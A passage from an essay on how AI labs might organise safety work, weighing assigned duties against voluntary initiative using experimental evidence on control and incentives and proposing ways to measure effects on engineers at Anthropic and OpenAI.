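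Assignment works best for tasks that a manager can name in advance. It gives people time for the task, so overwork is no longer a reason to skip it. It also settles who will do the task, so nobody waits for a colleague to volunteer. Assignment is especially valuable under the weakest-link rule, where the lab needs even its least willing engineer to take care.

But a lab can only assign tasks that someone has thought of, and Anthropic overlooked third-party evaluations in its effort. An engineer who was curious about how outside firms set up their tests might have found the open connection without being assigned to look for it.

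A duty also needs resources and enforcement. OpenAI's Superalignment team had an official mission but struggled to get computing power. California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies by continuing tests when it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak. People can also carry out a duty without achieving its purpose. Kroll and colleagues warn of staff who treat risk management procedures as an end in themselves. They describe how, before the fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the plane was safe because it had worked in a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in ways that pilots were never told about.

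### Whether duties displace initiative

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested whether people do less once someone imposes a minimum on them. One student had 120 points and could give any number of them to a second student, who received double. The second student could first choose to require a minimum gift. When the minimum was 10 points, students left free gave 23 on average. Those under the rule gave 17.5, and many of them said they took the rule as a sign of distrust. When the minimum was 20, the two groups gave almost the same amount, about 27 and 25 points, because the rule forced the least generous to give more.

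Later experiments by Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) also found that control discourages some people, but usually not by enough to cancel the benefit of the rule. Workplace evidence is even more reassuring. *Safety Leadership* (Clarke, 2013), a second meta-analysis, found that people whose managers actively watched for mistakes and corrected them did more safety work, both voluntary and required. Perhaps people judge how much safety matters by whether their manager checks on it or merely sets a low minimum.

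Colleagues who see 150 people assigned to security may also do less security work in their own time, especially if they are pure altruists. This does no harm if they move to a problem that nobody has been assigned.

A lab could try to get the benefits of both assigned and voluntary work by assigning hours instead of tasks. For instance, it could give every engineer four hours a month to work on the safety problem that worries them most. That would remove the excuse of having no time and let engineers follow their curiosity. Many would probably spend the hours on interesting research, so the lab would still have to assign the dull checks.

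### Watching what happens afterwards

Anthropic could count the unassigned safety work its 150 reassigned engineers do in the six months after returning to product teams and compare it with that of similar engineers who never moved. If those who moved do more, the duty taught them skills or habits that lasted. If they do less than before, they may have come to see safety as a job for whoever is assigned to it. The effect would then have outlasted the assignment, as it did in Haifa, where parents kept arriving late after the fine was removed. The comparison would be less reliable if managers picked engineers who already cared about security. To reduce this problem in its next reassignment, the company could list twice as many suitable teams as it needs and choose among them at random.

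A lab could test payment in the same way by randomly assigning teams to receive no reward, a small reward or a large one for each completed retest, then withdrawing the rewards after six months. If the small reward produces fewer retests than no reward, pay is displacing other motives. If the teams that had the large reward do fewer retests after it ends than the teams that never had one, the lab would have to keep paying or assign the work.

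Under SB 53, OpenAI's directors should now see a summary of anonymous concerns every quarter, which could show whether the dismissals silenced people at the company. Suppose the quarterly number of concerns fell from 40 before October 2026 to 20 afterwards, while a rival's fell only from 40 to 38. Fear would be a likely explanation, though OpenAI might have had fewer problems to report. An assessor could check by anonymously surveying a random sample of staff about whether they had seen something since October that they decided not to report.
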